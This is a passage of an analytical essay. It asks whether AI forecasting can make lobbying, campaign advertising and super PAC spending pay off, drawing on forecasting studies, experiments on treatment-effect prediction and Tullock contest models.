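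The invented legislature in the first section shows how large the irreducible part of forecasting error can be. It has 100 live bills that each have a 40% chance of passing and 900 dead ones that each have a 2% chance. A forecaster who gives every bill the average chance, 5.8%, gets a Brier score of 0.055. One who knows which bills are live gets 0.042, which is only 24% lower. If nothing more can be known about the bills, better AI could not reduce the score further.

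Researchers can observe this floor directly only in invented examples. Two studies from before the current generation of AI suggested that it was high. In 2016 Travis Martin, Duncan Watts and colleagues used very detailed data on Twitter users and their past success to predict how widely posts would spread. Their best models explained less than half of the variation. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported on a contest in which 160 teams predicted outcomes for children and families, such as school grades and evictions, from thousands of facts about each family. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables.

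Neither study proves that the outcomes were unpredictable, since a better method or better data might have predicted them better. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) holds that predictability in social systems has a limit and that nobody yet knows what it is.

Newer systems have improved some forecasts, but they have not necessarily moved the limit on how accurate forecasts can be. Irreducible uncertainty depends on what information exists, so a better forecaster can only get closer to that limit. AI could move it by creating new information, for example by interviewing thousands of voters a day. The tournaments don't measure how close forecasters are to the limit, because they compare forecasters with one another and not with the best possible forecast. When bots and professionals score almost the same, they may both be close to the limit or missing the same things.

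Some errors clearly come from ignorance. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o, now an old model, could predict conflict escalation. In 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, it missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model predicted all five using eleven numbers about recent events, without data on which country each case came from. Its reported score implies that it also raised about 17 false alarms. The warning signs existed and GPT-4o failed to use them, but the same signs appeared in many cases where no escalation followed.

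Timing is also part of the limit. Nay's Brier score improved from 0.029 to 0.021 as bills moved through Congress, because new information emerged that nobody could have had at the start. A spender who waits gets a better forecast, but fewer decisions remain open by then. When a bill is first drafted, a lobbyist may be able to change a clause with one meeting, but it is almost impossible to predict whether the bill will advance. By the time the forecast is reliable, the text may be fixed and every rival may have hired lobbyists too.

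The irreducible part is plausibly larger in politics than in many other fields, partly because a few people make the important decisions, and their choices don't average out the way those of millions of shoppers do. Leaders can also turn a bill into something else, as when a bill about tsunami warnings became the 21st Century Cures Act. Some outcomes depend on shocks. The solar tax credit that Kang traced became law only through the 2008 bank bailout, so anyone forecasting its passage in 2007 would have needed to foresee a financial crisis. Nay warns that patterns in past data can change without notice, as they might when a party changes its leader or the Senate changes its rules.

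### Many bets with a small edge

Someone who accepts all of this can still argue that AI forecasts will be profitable. A casino can't predict any single spin of a roulette wheel, but it makes money because it has a small edge on each of many bets. In the same way, a planner with many opportunities could profit without knowing which bills will pass, as long as its forecasts were calibrated and slightly better than everyone else's.

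Nay makes a version of this argument about the 2009 stimulus law, which cost $831 billion. A change of 10 percentage points in its forecast probability of passing changes the expected spending by $83.1 billion. A slightly better forecast of such a law could be very valuable to an investor who holds shares in construction companies, but a lobbyist's client profits only if the lobbying changes the outcome.

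Suppose, though, that a planner does have an edge in choosing where to spend. In a simple case, each $1 bet either doubles or disappears, and the planner wins 52% of the time, making an average profit of 4 cents per bet. The table shows the chance that the planner has lost money overall after a given number of bets. In the last two columns, the results of any two bets are correlated because some shocks affect many bets at once.

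| Number of bets | Independent bets | Correlation of 0.01 | Correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 39% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 35% | 43% |
| 10,000 | almost zero | 35% | 43% |

If the bets are independent, the argument works, but only with thousands of them. Political spenders rarely have that many. Companies in Neretina's data lobbied on about 21 bills per Congress, and the crypto industry's super PACs faced 18 competitive races in 2026. With so few bets, luck mostly determines the result.

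Making more bets reduces risk much less when the bets are even slightly correlated. If the correlation between bets is 0.01, a planner that makes 10,000 of them is about as likely to lose money as one that makes 100 independent bets, and further bets hardly help. Political bets are often correlated, because one election can change the prospects of every bill and candidate a company has backed, as the crypto groups found in 2026. Similarly, a lobbying firm that handled thousands of tariff exemption requests could lose all of them to a single change of policy at the trade agency.

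A good bet can be worth taking even when the chance of losing money is high. A company worth $100 billion can afford to lose $1 million, and its shareholders own shares in many other companies. If it knew that a lobbying campaign was worth $1.2 million on average, it should pay $1 million for it, even if it could do so only once. But the company has to trust the forecast, and with few bets it has no good way to check whether the planner's edge is real.

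This is hardest when payoffs are rare and large. In the previous section's example, a $1 million effort that would bring in $15 million if it succeeded was worth funding only if its chance of success was above 6.7%. A planner who puts that chance at 8% expects an average profit of $200,000 per effort, but if the true chance is 6%, the average result is a loss of $100,000. Reliably telling 8% from 6% takes about 1,400 similar efforts, which would cost $1.4 billion. A planner could build a record of calibration more cheaply by forecasting events its client isn't paying to influence, and AI can make thousands of those forecasts. But a good record on ordinary bills may not carry over to something like the 2004 tax holiday, since Congress has passed only one such holiday.

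## Forecasting what a payment would change

Suppose two AI planners advise a company on a bill that would be worth $20 million to it. Both forecast a 35% chance that the bill passes if the company spends $500,000 on lobbying. The optimistic planner puts the chance without lobbying at 30%, which makes the lobbying worth $1 million. The skeptical planner puts it at 34.9%, which makes the lobbying worth $20,000. If the company lobbies, both planners get the same Brier score whether or not the bill passes. They would still be tied after a thousand such bills if the company lobbied on all of them, because nobody would see what happens without the lobbying.

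A forecast of an effect compares the outcome with a treatment to the outcome without it. Only one of those outcomes ever occurs, so nobody can score the forecast from a single case, as they could a forecast of an event. Scoring it requires an experiment that assigns the treatment at random.

Medicine has thousands of such experiments, and they show how easily forecasts can seem to draw on knowledge of a treatment's effects when they rely on other information. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) had AI models forecast how much better or worse treated patients did than the comparison group in 7,207 clinical trials, first with the drug's name and description shown and then with them hidden. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, had 57% less squared error than guessing the average effect every time, and 46% less with the drug hidden. A simpler model trained on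 past trials had 21% less error with the drug shown and 30% less with it hidden, so information about the drug made its forecasts worse.

Most of the apparent skill therefore came from other details, such as the disease and how the trial measured success. The test understates how much knowing the drug helps, because a model could name the type of drug from the rest of the description 45% of the time.

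Hiding the payment in the same way would not isolate the effect of lobbying in lobbying records. A model given data on which bills companies lobbied on will forecast passage better than one without it, even if lobbying does nothing, because lobbyists choose bills that are already advancing. Koyun's test avoids this problem because nearly all the trials assigned patients at random.

### What political professionals can predict

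Campaigns already pay for forecasts of effects, since choosing a message means predicting how it will affect voters. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested how good those predictions are. The study used 172 written messages on 21 issues, including marijuana and student debt, and randomly assigned about 23,000 people to read some of them or none. Then 1,524 political practitioners and about 21,000 members of the public predicted how well each message had worked. Of the practitioners, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024).

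Practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would be more persuasive. The public overestimated how persuasive the messages were, and after the researchers allowed for that, the practitioners had no meaningful advantage. Long experience and knowledge of the issue didn't help either. Sampling noise may explain part of the result, because fewer than 400 people on average read each message, so even a perfect forecaster would have disagreed with some of the measured effects. But a campaign that relies on a consultant's instinct to choose between messages is probably getting little for its money.

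People do better in some other settings. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast the effects of seven messages about masks. Their forecasts correlated with the results, though every group overestimated the effects. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive in forecasting interventions* found that practitioners identified more of the interventions that worked, while academics identified more of those that didn't. If the same held for lobbying, the practitioners' strength would be more useful to the trade association choosing among twenty efforts, because missing an effort that works costs it $14 million and funding one that doesn't costs $1 million.

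### AI forecasts of experiments

Language models have done much better than individual practitioners, though on different tests. For *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues gathered 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and about 119,000 participants. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, the material that each group in an experiment had seen, and had it simulate how a representative sample would answer. They used the difference between two groups' simulated answers as the forecast of the effect.

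The 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* reported a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's forecasts and the experiments' real effects. The forecasts were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. They remained accurate for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just recalling results.

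People matched GPT-4 here but did barely better than chance in the study by Broockman and colleagues. Pooling many people's guesses cancels much of their individual error. It is also probably easier to tell a strong intervention from a weak one across 70 different experiments than to rank eight messages about student debt. Megastudies, which test many interventions on the same outcome at once, are closer to the choice a campaign faces. Across 15 megastudies with 606 effects, GPT-4's correlations were lower, but similar to those of pooled experts.

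GPT-4 also overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology. Campaigns can still use the forecasts to choose the best of ten ads, because doubling every forecast leaves their order unchanged, but the error matters when they decide whether to advertise at all. If an ad has to raise support by 1 point to be worth its cost, and GPT-4 forecasts 1.5 points, the true effect is probably about 0.75 points and the campaign loses money. Campaigns can correct for this by halving the forecasts, but they know to do so only because researchers had 70 experiments to compare the forecasts with.

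*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the best test of recent models. Vivalt gave models economists' registered plans for studies on subjects such as tutoring, job search and saving, and asked them to predict the results. Most of the studies were randomized trials. The models had no web access, and Vivalt scored each one only on papers that first appeared after its training data ended.

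GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the test, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations and a mean error of 0.098. Always predicting the average effect of the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082. Astra's forecasts were also close to the right size. The line relating them to the results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean that the two rose by equal amounts.

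After allowing for noise in the studies' own results, Astra's squared error was about 55% lower than the simple average's. That corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 0.7 in the formula for choosing the best of several options, which is higher than that of any imperfect forecast in the ten-ad example. But this accuracy comes from comparing very different programs, which is easier than comparing ten ads for one candidate.

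Vivalt also asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. Wider ranges tended to go with larger errors, so a spender can get some warning about which effects are hard to predict.

The main weakness is that the sample may be unusually easy to forecast. Of 14,103 questions drawn from the study plans, only 1,459 remained after matching and screening, and economists who write detailed plans may run more predictable studies. Vivalt also can't completely rule out that some results leaked into the training data. But the forecasts beat the simple average even after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had forecast best.

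### Realistic answers, wrong effects

A vendor selling simulated voters to a campaign will probably say that the voters' answers match real polls. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that such a match is poor evidence that the simulation can predict a message's effect. They had three small, older models simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of encouraging concern about climate change.

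The models' simulated answers were nearly as close to the real ones as the predictions of simple regressions. But the models' effect estimates missed by around 9 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the regressions. Giving the models examples of real answers from similar people made the simulated answers more realistic but made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine comparisons.

The errors were largest for what people did rather than what they believed. Among the real participants, the correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was only 0.11, while in the simulation by GPT-4o-mini, one of the models, it was 0.39. A campaign that relied on such a model might conclude that changing opinions with an ad will also change votes. Newer models may not make this mistake, but finding out would require comparing their predictions with real effects on voting.

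Simulated listeners can also mislead a campaign about which chatbot to use. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) recorded how people's beliefs changed during conversations with an AI persuader. About half of the people barely changed their beliefs, while the rest shifted early and then partly reverted. Ordinary language models playing the listener did not show this pattern, and replacing them with a more realistic simulation changed the ranking of the AI persuaders.

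### Why lobbying is different

People who forecast the effects of messages can learn from many experiments, including campaigns' own ad tests. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. Its predictions for studies it had not seen matched the spread of people's answers 26% better than before the training. That is a gain in realism, so Li and Ji's warning applies, but researchers could also use the same data to train and check a model on effects.

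Lobbying and contributions have almost no such record. Kalla and Broockman's experiment with congressional offices could show an effect only on access. Judging by their titles, none of the 36 papers in Vivalt's main sample is about lobbying or contributions. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) found that language models provide a lot of predictive information about some economic variables and much less about others, so skill at forecasting tutoring results may not carry over to tax bills.

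Even if it did carry over, the errors would be too large for many lobbying decisions. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the standard deviation depends on the outcome's probability. At a probability of 10%, the standard deviation is 30 percentage points, so an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 1.6 points. The table compares errors of that size with the effect lobbying needs to break even.

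| Example | Chance without lobbying | Effect needed to break even | Error of 0.053 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 of lobbying for a $20 million exemption | 30% | 2.5 points | 2.4 points |
| $3 million for a $500 million policy | 10% | 0.6 points | 1.6 points |
| $3 million for a $5 billion policy | 10% | 0.06 points | 1.6 points |

In the middle row, the error is worth $8 million, nearly three times the cost of the lobbying. Kang estimated that lobbying changed an energy policy's chance of passing by 0.05 points on average, about a thirtieth of the error.

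This comparison is rough, because forecasting errors tend to be smaller where effects are smaller. If Kang is right, a model that always predicted no effect would be wrong by only about 0.05 points on average. That model would be useless for deciding which bills to lobby on, so a small error alone doesn't show that a model can forecast the effects of lobbying.

Large differences in returns should be easier to predict. In de Figueiredo and Silverman's study, for example, lobbying by universities paid off only where they had a legislator on an appropriations committee. A planner could use that difference without predicting returns to the percentage point. But committee membership is public, and university lobbyists presumably know how much it matters. An AI system would have to find differences almost as large that lobbyists have missed.

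Lobbying differences of this kind are interactions, meaning that the effect of one thing depends on another. AI may be worse at predicting interactions than main effects. *The AI interviewer* cites research by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions.

### Reading the literature better

An AI planner could still learn something from existing studies of lobbying. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026), a language model reran the calculations behind 4,452 economics articles using their authors' posted data and code. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices (78%), though many may be minor. It also developed a new extension of the analysis for 923 articles.

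A planner could do the same for lobbying research. It might check whether an estimate holds up when a company's spending is divided among bills differently, or notice that the $220 return on lobbying for the 2004 tax holiday leaves out foreign taxes. This would keep clients from relying on the worst estimates.

AI would not supply the missing experiments. Rerunning the code of Huneeus and Kim's 2018 study, for example, would reproduce two very different estimates, one with an instrumental variable and one without, but would not show which is closer to the truth. Selection also distorts the underlying records, however carefully AI reads them.

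AI forecasts may reproduce this distortion. Of the 39 papers that Vivalt started with, 37 used some form of randomization, so a model that forecast their published results was mostly forecasting real effects. Most lobbying studies are not randomized. A model trained to match their published estimates would be rewarded for predicting the selection bias along with the effect, so it could score well while greatly overstating what lobbying does.

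### Asking "what if we pay?"

Another approach is to ask an event forecaster how likely the bill is to pass if the company lobbies, and how likely it is to pass if the company doesn't. The difference between these conditional forecasts may not be the effect of lobbying. In the invented legislature where lobbying does nothing, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who knew only whether a company had lobbied would correctly answer 20% and 3%.

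The blogger Dynomight makes this argument in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, about a proposal to make decisions using betting markets. Tesla's board, for example, could set up two markets on the company's share price, one that cancels all bets unless the board fires Elon Musk and one that cancels them unless he stays. Even if the price were lower in the first market, firing Musk might still be a good idea. The board might fire him because the share price was collapsing, so traders would expect a low price if he were fired, whatever effect the firing had. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, uses a similar example, an invented market on whether electing Hillary Clinton would lead to a nuclear attack.

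Letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem, according to Dynomight. Suppose a trade association promises to fund whichever of two campaigns has the higher price. A trader is sure that campaign A has a 60% chance of success. Campaign B is either certain to succeed or certain to fail, and the trader thinks it has a 59% chance of being the kind that succeeds. The trader should still pay more for a bet on B, because if B is hopeless, other traders may find out and its price will fall, so B won't be funded and the trader will get a refund. The prices would therefore rank B above A, although the trader thinks A is slightly more likely to succeed.

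Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed futarchy, disagrees. He argues that prices will settle on whichever conditional forecast wins the most bets, and that decision makers should use that same forecast. But he pointed out in 2013 that prices can be badly distorted when decision makers know things that traders don't. This distortion disappears if the forecaster knows everything the decision maker knows, because the decision then reveals nothing new.

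An AI planner that makes its own spending decisions has the information behind its current choices, but not all the information behind the past choices it learned from. Earlier lobbyists chose bills partly based on private conversations that nobody recorded, so the planner can't determine how much of their success came from lobbying and how much from knowing which bills had a real chance of passing.

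*Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much error comes from confusing association with effect. It covers models that forecast a series of numbers, such as sales, from past data and planned changes, such as prices. Researchers ask a model to estimate the effect of the same change twice, first using data in which other factors influenced past changes, then using data in which past changes were random. The gap between the two estimates measures this error. A model that ignored the change altogether would also have no gap, so a gap of zero doesn't show that a model understands effects. Using this method for lobbying would require companies to lobby at random in some cases, which they don't normally do.

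### Learning by spending

A planner could create that randomness by varying its own spending. This is practical in advertising, and campaigns already do it when they test ads on survey respondents. A campaign can also send mail to randomly chosen households and check public records to see who voted, though the records don't show which candidate they chose. In the Yale release, Kalla advises campaigns to use survey experiments instead of trusting their instincts.

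AI forecasts can make these tests cheaper. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used a language model's predictions of participants' outcomes to remove some of the noise from trials. In one setting, this improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more participants. With a gain that large, the campaign that needed 5,600 respondents per ad to reach an accuracy of 0.6 would need about 3,700, saving about $47,000 on ten ads. Random assignment still protects the result from bias if the predictions are poor.

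Forecasts can also help a campaign choose which ads to test, and the ad with the highest expected effect is not always the best one to test. Suppose one ad is certain to raise support by 1.2 points, and another is equally likely to raise it by 2 points or not at all. Without a test, the campaign should use the safe ad. With an accurate test of the risky ad, it would use each ad half the time, for an average gain of 1.6 points. In Vivalt's data, ranking interventions by the top of their forecast range instead of by the average would change 21% to 40% of the choices in the top tenth. But some of those high limits may reflect only small, noisy studies.

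There is little public evidence of how much campaigns and lobbying firms used AI to forecast effects in 2025 and 2026. Bickley reports that people in polling, market research and public consultation are increasingly discussing simulated respondents as a faster and cheaper way to test ideas. The best-documented practice in campaigns is still testing ads on real people, as Swayable's clients do. Lobbyists don't have to report what software they use, so private use could be much wider than is publicly known.

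Learning by experiment is far harder in lobbying. Suppose a company follows 21 bills per Congress, a typical number, and tosses a coin to decide whether to lobby on each one. Detecting an effect of 1.2 points takes about 19,600 bills, so the company would need nearly 1,900 years. A lobbying firm that could randomize 1,000 bills per Congress across all its clients would need about 40 years. By then, few of the original legislators would still be in office, and the results might no longer apply.

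Clients would also object, because a company that cares about a $500 million policy won't agree to stay silent at random. If it did agree, people in Congress might notice and conclude that the company no longer cared, so the experiment would measure the effect of a conspicuous silence. Unlike people in an ad test, whose answers rarely affect each other, legislators talk to each other and vote on the same bill, so a lobbyist who persuades one member may influence several others, including some in the control group.

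Agency decisions are easier to experiment on, because there are more of them and each concerns one company. A group of law firms handling tariff exemption requests could choose at random which applications get a follow-up call from a lobbyist. At the 14.6% approval rate in the China program, they would need about 2,600 requests to detect an effect of 3.9 percentage points, the size that Fotak and colleagues associated with a large increase in Republican giving. That is more than a third of the requests listed companies made in that program. The firms would also have to finish before the program closed, and the next one might have different rules and officials.

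Lobbyists could learn faster about intermediate steps, such as getting a meeting. Suppose a firm sends two versions of a meeting request to random halves of the 435 House offices, and about 43% of offices normally agree to a meeting. With one mailing, the firm could detect a difference of about 13 percentage points between the versions. With twenty mailings, it could detect a difference of about 3 points if an office's answers to different requests were independent. An AI system could write the versions, track the replies and improve the next request. The firm would learn how to get more meetings, but it would still have to guess how much a meeting changes the chance of a favorable decision.

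## How rivals, officials and voters respond

Rivals, officials and voters can all react to political spending, and their reactions may cancel much of what a spender gains by predicting better. Forecasts of what a payment would change usually leave these reactions out. For example, a lobbying firm that learned which emails win meetings would keep its advantage only until other firms copied the emails.

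### A contest over one prize

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock, who had asked why there was so little money in politics, described a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. As in a raffle, neither side gets its money back. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) calls this the best-known example of a contest in which the biggest spender can still lose.

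Suppose two trade associations want opposite versions of a tariff rule, getting its way is worth $20 million to each, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. If each spends $5 million, each has a 50% chance, worth $10 million, and an expected profit of $5 million. If only one of them changed its spending, going up to $6 million would raise its chance to 54.5% and going down to $4 million would lower it to 44.4%, but either change would cut its expected profit to about $4.9 million. Neither gains by changing its spending alone, so each spends $5 million, a quarter of the prize.

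Now suppose one association has forecasts that make its money 1.5 times as effective, perhaps because they show which officials are still undecided. If it spends x and its rival spends y, its chance of winning is:

chance = 1.5x ÷ (1.5x + y)

If the better-informed side spends x and its rival spends y to compete for a prize V, another dollar adds 1.5yV ÷ (1.5x + y)² to the better-informed side's expected winnings, or 1.5xV ÷ (1.5x + y)² to the rival's. Each side spends until its next dollar adds one dollar, so both expressions equal 1 and x equals y. Each side then spends 1.5V ÷ 2.5², or 0.24 of the prize. The better-informed side wins 60% of the time, and its expected profit rises from 0.25 of the prize to 0.36.

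| Who has the forecasts | Spending by each side | First side's chance of winning | First side's profit | Second side's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $5.0 million | 50% | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| First side only | $4.8 million | 60% | $7.2 million | $3.2 million |
| Both | $5.0 million | 50% | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |

The second side spends slightly less than its original $5 million because its money works less well. This raises the first side's profit to $7.2 million, from the $7.0 million it would have made if the second side had kept spending $5 million. The first side's advantage disappears only when the second side gets the forecasts too.

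Both sides have a reason to buy the forecasts. The first to buy gains $2.2 million, and the other then gains $1.8 million by catching up. If the forecasts cost $1 million, both sides will buy them and each will make a profit of $4 million instead of $5 million, so only the company selling the forecasts will be better off.

The 60% figure doesn't depend on the exact shape of the cost curve. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) uses a different curve and gets the same odds when both sides have equal prizes and costs. But the odds do depend on how much the rule is worth to each side. If it were worth three times as much to the second association, that association would spend three times as much, and the first would win only a third of the time despite its forecasts.

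Forecasts might instead show a spender which contests are worth fighting. Suppose the rule is equally likely to be worth $36 million or $4 million to whichever side wins, and only the first side knows which. It does best by spending $8 million on the valuable rules and nothing on the others. The second side can't tell them apart, so it spends $4 million every time. The first side wins two-thirds of the valuable contests and none of the rest, or a third overall. Its average profit is $8 million, compared with $4 million for its rival and $5 million for each side if neither knew. The better planner may therefore lose most of its contests, which is another reason to distrust a super PAC's win rate. Here too, if both sides know the value, each side's average profit returns to $5 million.

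### How often rivals cancel each other

Tullock's contest greatly overestimates how much companies spend on lobbying. It implies that Kang's coal coalition would spend $200 million on the average policy, a quarter of the $802 million the policy was worth to it and nearly 700 times what the coalition typically spent. Diminishing returns explain some of the gap. If doubling a side's spending raised its weight in the contest by only 22%, as Kang estimated, each side would spend about 7% of the prize, which is still $58 million. Most of the remaining gap arises because spending alone decides who wins in Tullock's contest, while in Kang's model a policy's chance of passing is nearly settled before anyone lobbies.

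Rivals also cancel less of each other's effect than Tullock's contest model implies. In that model, two equal sides that spend the same amount cancel each other completely. Kang estimated that competing energy lobbies cancel only about 20% of the direct effects of lobbying. If that held generally, a client would keep about 80% of the effect a planner forecast.

That estimate is probably too low for some subjects, because Kang's model includes four coalitions of energy companies but leaves out the environmental groups that often oppose them on coal and oil. It is also an average across policies. If one policy in five drew an equally strong opponent and the others drew none, lobbies would cancel about a fifth of the total effect, but a company facing an opponent would get nothing for its money. A planner that could predict only where opponents will turn up would still be valuable.

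It is hard to say how often lobbying meets opposition. Disclosure filings list the bills a client lobbied on but not which side the client took, so two companies lobbying on the same bill may be allies or opponents.

Opposition is easier to see in elections. In the New York primary that Alex Bores lost, the pro-industry super PAC Leading the Future began attacking him, and groups partly funded by Anthropic then supported him (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. A forecast of the attack ads' effect on Bores would have been of little use without a forecast of that response.

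A campaign's money buys less even if the other side matches it only some of the time. In the evenly balanced Senate race described earlier, each extra percentage point of winning chance cost $500,000. If the other side fully matches the money half the time, each point costs $1 million on average.

### What officials can charge

Officials who learn how much their help is worth can ask for more. Suppose a committee chair has one seat left at a fundraising dinner and five companies want it. Each knows only that the seat is worth $400,000 to them on average. They will bid the price up to nearly $400,000, so the winner can expect to gain almost nothing. Now suppose forecasts show that the seat is worth $1 million to one company, $700,000 to another and $100,000 to each of the other three. The first company can win the seat by giving just over $700,000, and it gains nearly $300,000. The chair's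 campaign raises about $300,000 more than it would have without the forecasts. The seat now goes to the company that values it most, which adds $600,000 in value on average, but half of that goes to the campaign.

The $5,000 cap on a PAC's gifts stops the bidding long before that, since all five companies would happily pay that much. The chair then has to choose in some other way, perhaps by which one employs the most people in the district. The cap lets the winner keep nearly all the value of the seat, but a better forecast won't help a company win the seat. Many PACs give less than the cap, so either most access is worth little or officials rarely charge what they could.

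Officials have more room to raise the price of a favor when payments fall outside the caps. Federal law doesn't limit donations to a president's inaugural committee, but earlier committees often set their own limits. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes how Donald Trump dropped that practice after the 2024 election and welcomed very large corporate gifts, including millions from the AI industry. The center, which campaigns for tighter rules, calls this an invitation to bribery. Its account is consistent with officials setting the terms, but it doesn't show that any company paid more because it had learned what a favor was worth.

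Time is scarce as well, and even donors seldom got a meeting with senior staff in Kalla and Broockman's experiment. If every lobbying firm used AI to write better requests, congressional offices would still have the same number of senior staff, so the average firm would get no more meetings than before. People who already have access, such as former Senate aides, could charge more for it.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

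A forecast can also change the event it predicts, if the people involved learn of it. Suppose a bill has a 60% chance of passing if nobody publishes a forecast. Opponents lobby harder when they think the bill will pass, and their lobbying lowers its chance by half a point for each point a published forecast is above 40%. If a forecaster publishes 60%, the chance falls to 50% and the forecast is wrong. Only a forecast of about 53% would still be right after publication. To find it, the forecaster has to know how much lobbying changes the bill's chance, and nobody can yet forecast that kind of effect reliably.

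A high forecast can also make a bill more likely to pass, if opponents give up because passage looks certain.

Keeping a forecast private helps only until the spender acts on it. Super PACs have to report large election expenditures within 48 hours, or 24 hours near election day, so an opponent can see within days that someone has found a neglected race. Lobbying reports come out quarterly, so a lobbyist's spending can go unnoticed for months. In October 2026 Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stronger AI rules, announced $1.2 million of ads against three House candidates, a sitting Democrat and two Republicans. Leading the Future, a larger group, had backed all three, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). Its public spending had in effect given Guardrails Alliance a list of targets.

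Past returns predict future returns less well as more people act on them. If every university with a legislator on an appropriations committee started lobbying on the advice of AI planners, they would compete for much the same money, and the good returns that de Figueiredo and Silverman found would fall. A planner trained on the old data would then overestimate the next university's returns.

### Voters who dislike the money

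Voters can also turn against a candidate because of who pays for the ads. AI companies had good reason to worry about this in 2026. An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). About two-thirds opposed building new data centers.

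*AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) describes another survey, of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, all states with close Senate races. Three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC. A quarter said they would switch parties to support a candidate who took a strong stance against AI companies and data centers.

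There are good reasons to discount those numbers. The pollster, Guardrails Action, is an advocacy group allied with the super PAC that was running ads against AI-backed candidates. The question, as reported, describes super PACs giving to candidates, which they can't legally do. Saying "less likely" in a survey is also easy, but few people abandon their party over one issue.

But a much smaller backlash could still matter. In a Senate race with 4 million voters, $2 million of advertising wins about 10,000 votes. Suppose 2 million people would otherwise vote for the candidate, and three-quarters of them dislike AI money. If one in 150 of those people acted on that dislike, the candidate would lose 10,000 votes, cancelling the gain from the ads. Neither polls nor the spender could detect a shift that small.

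The 2026 results are harder to interpret. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which supports AI safety laws, said that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Bores also had heavy outside support, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the backlash. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had openly criticized AI super PACs, won his state Senate primary the same week. His win shows that a candidate can criticize the industry and still win, but not that the criticism helped. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

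The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) reports that the two main AI networks cut their spending by more than four-fifths after the primaries, to $8.5 million in the run-up to the general election, and attributes the drop mainly to public opinion. Another possible reason is that persuasion works better in primaries, so a super PAC that understood the research would have spent more of its money there even if voters liked AI. White sees the crypto industry's losses in November as a sign of backlash against tech money, but the Democrats' good year could also explain them.

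Donors can face a backlash too. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future in the fall after pressure from tech workers. A planner that had counted on that money would have had to cut its budget by a sixth or more, for a reason unrelated to any race.

Voters also dislike some campaign uses of AI, according to *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026), which reports on a national survey for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. An AI planner has an advantage here over an AI-generated ad because voters never see the planner.

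### Who gains

Better prediction could favor the biggest spenders, because a forecast costs about the same whatever the size of the budget it guides. If a tool made political money 20% more effective, it would be worth $10 million to an industry group with a $50 million budget and $20,000 to a local charity with a $100,000 budget. If the tool cost $50,000, only the industry group would buy it. Hewitt and colleagues found that campaigns' ad testing already favors big spenders in this way.

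Tullock's contest model supports the same conclusion. In a contest over $20 million, a side whose money is already 1.5 times as effective as its rival's would gain $2.4 million from a further 1.5-fold improvement, while the weaker side would gain $1.8 million from the same improvement. The stronger side would therefore outbid the weaker if a vendor sold the tool to only one of them.

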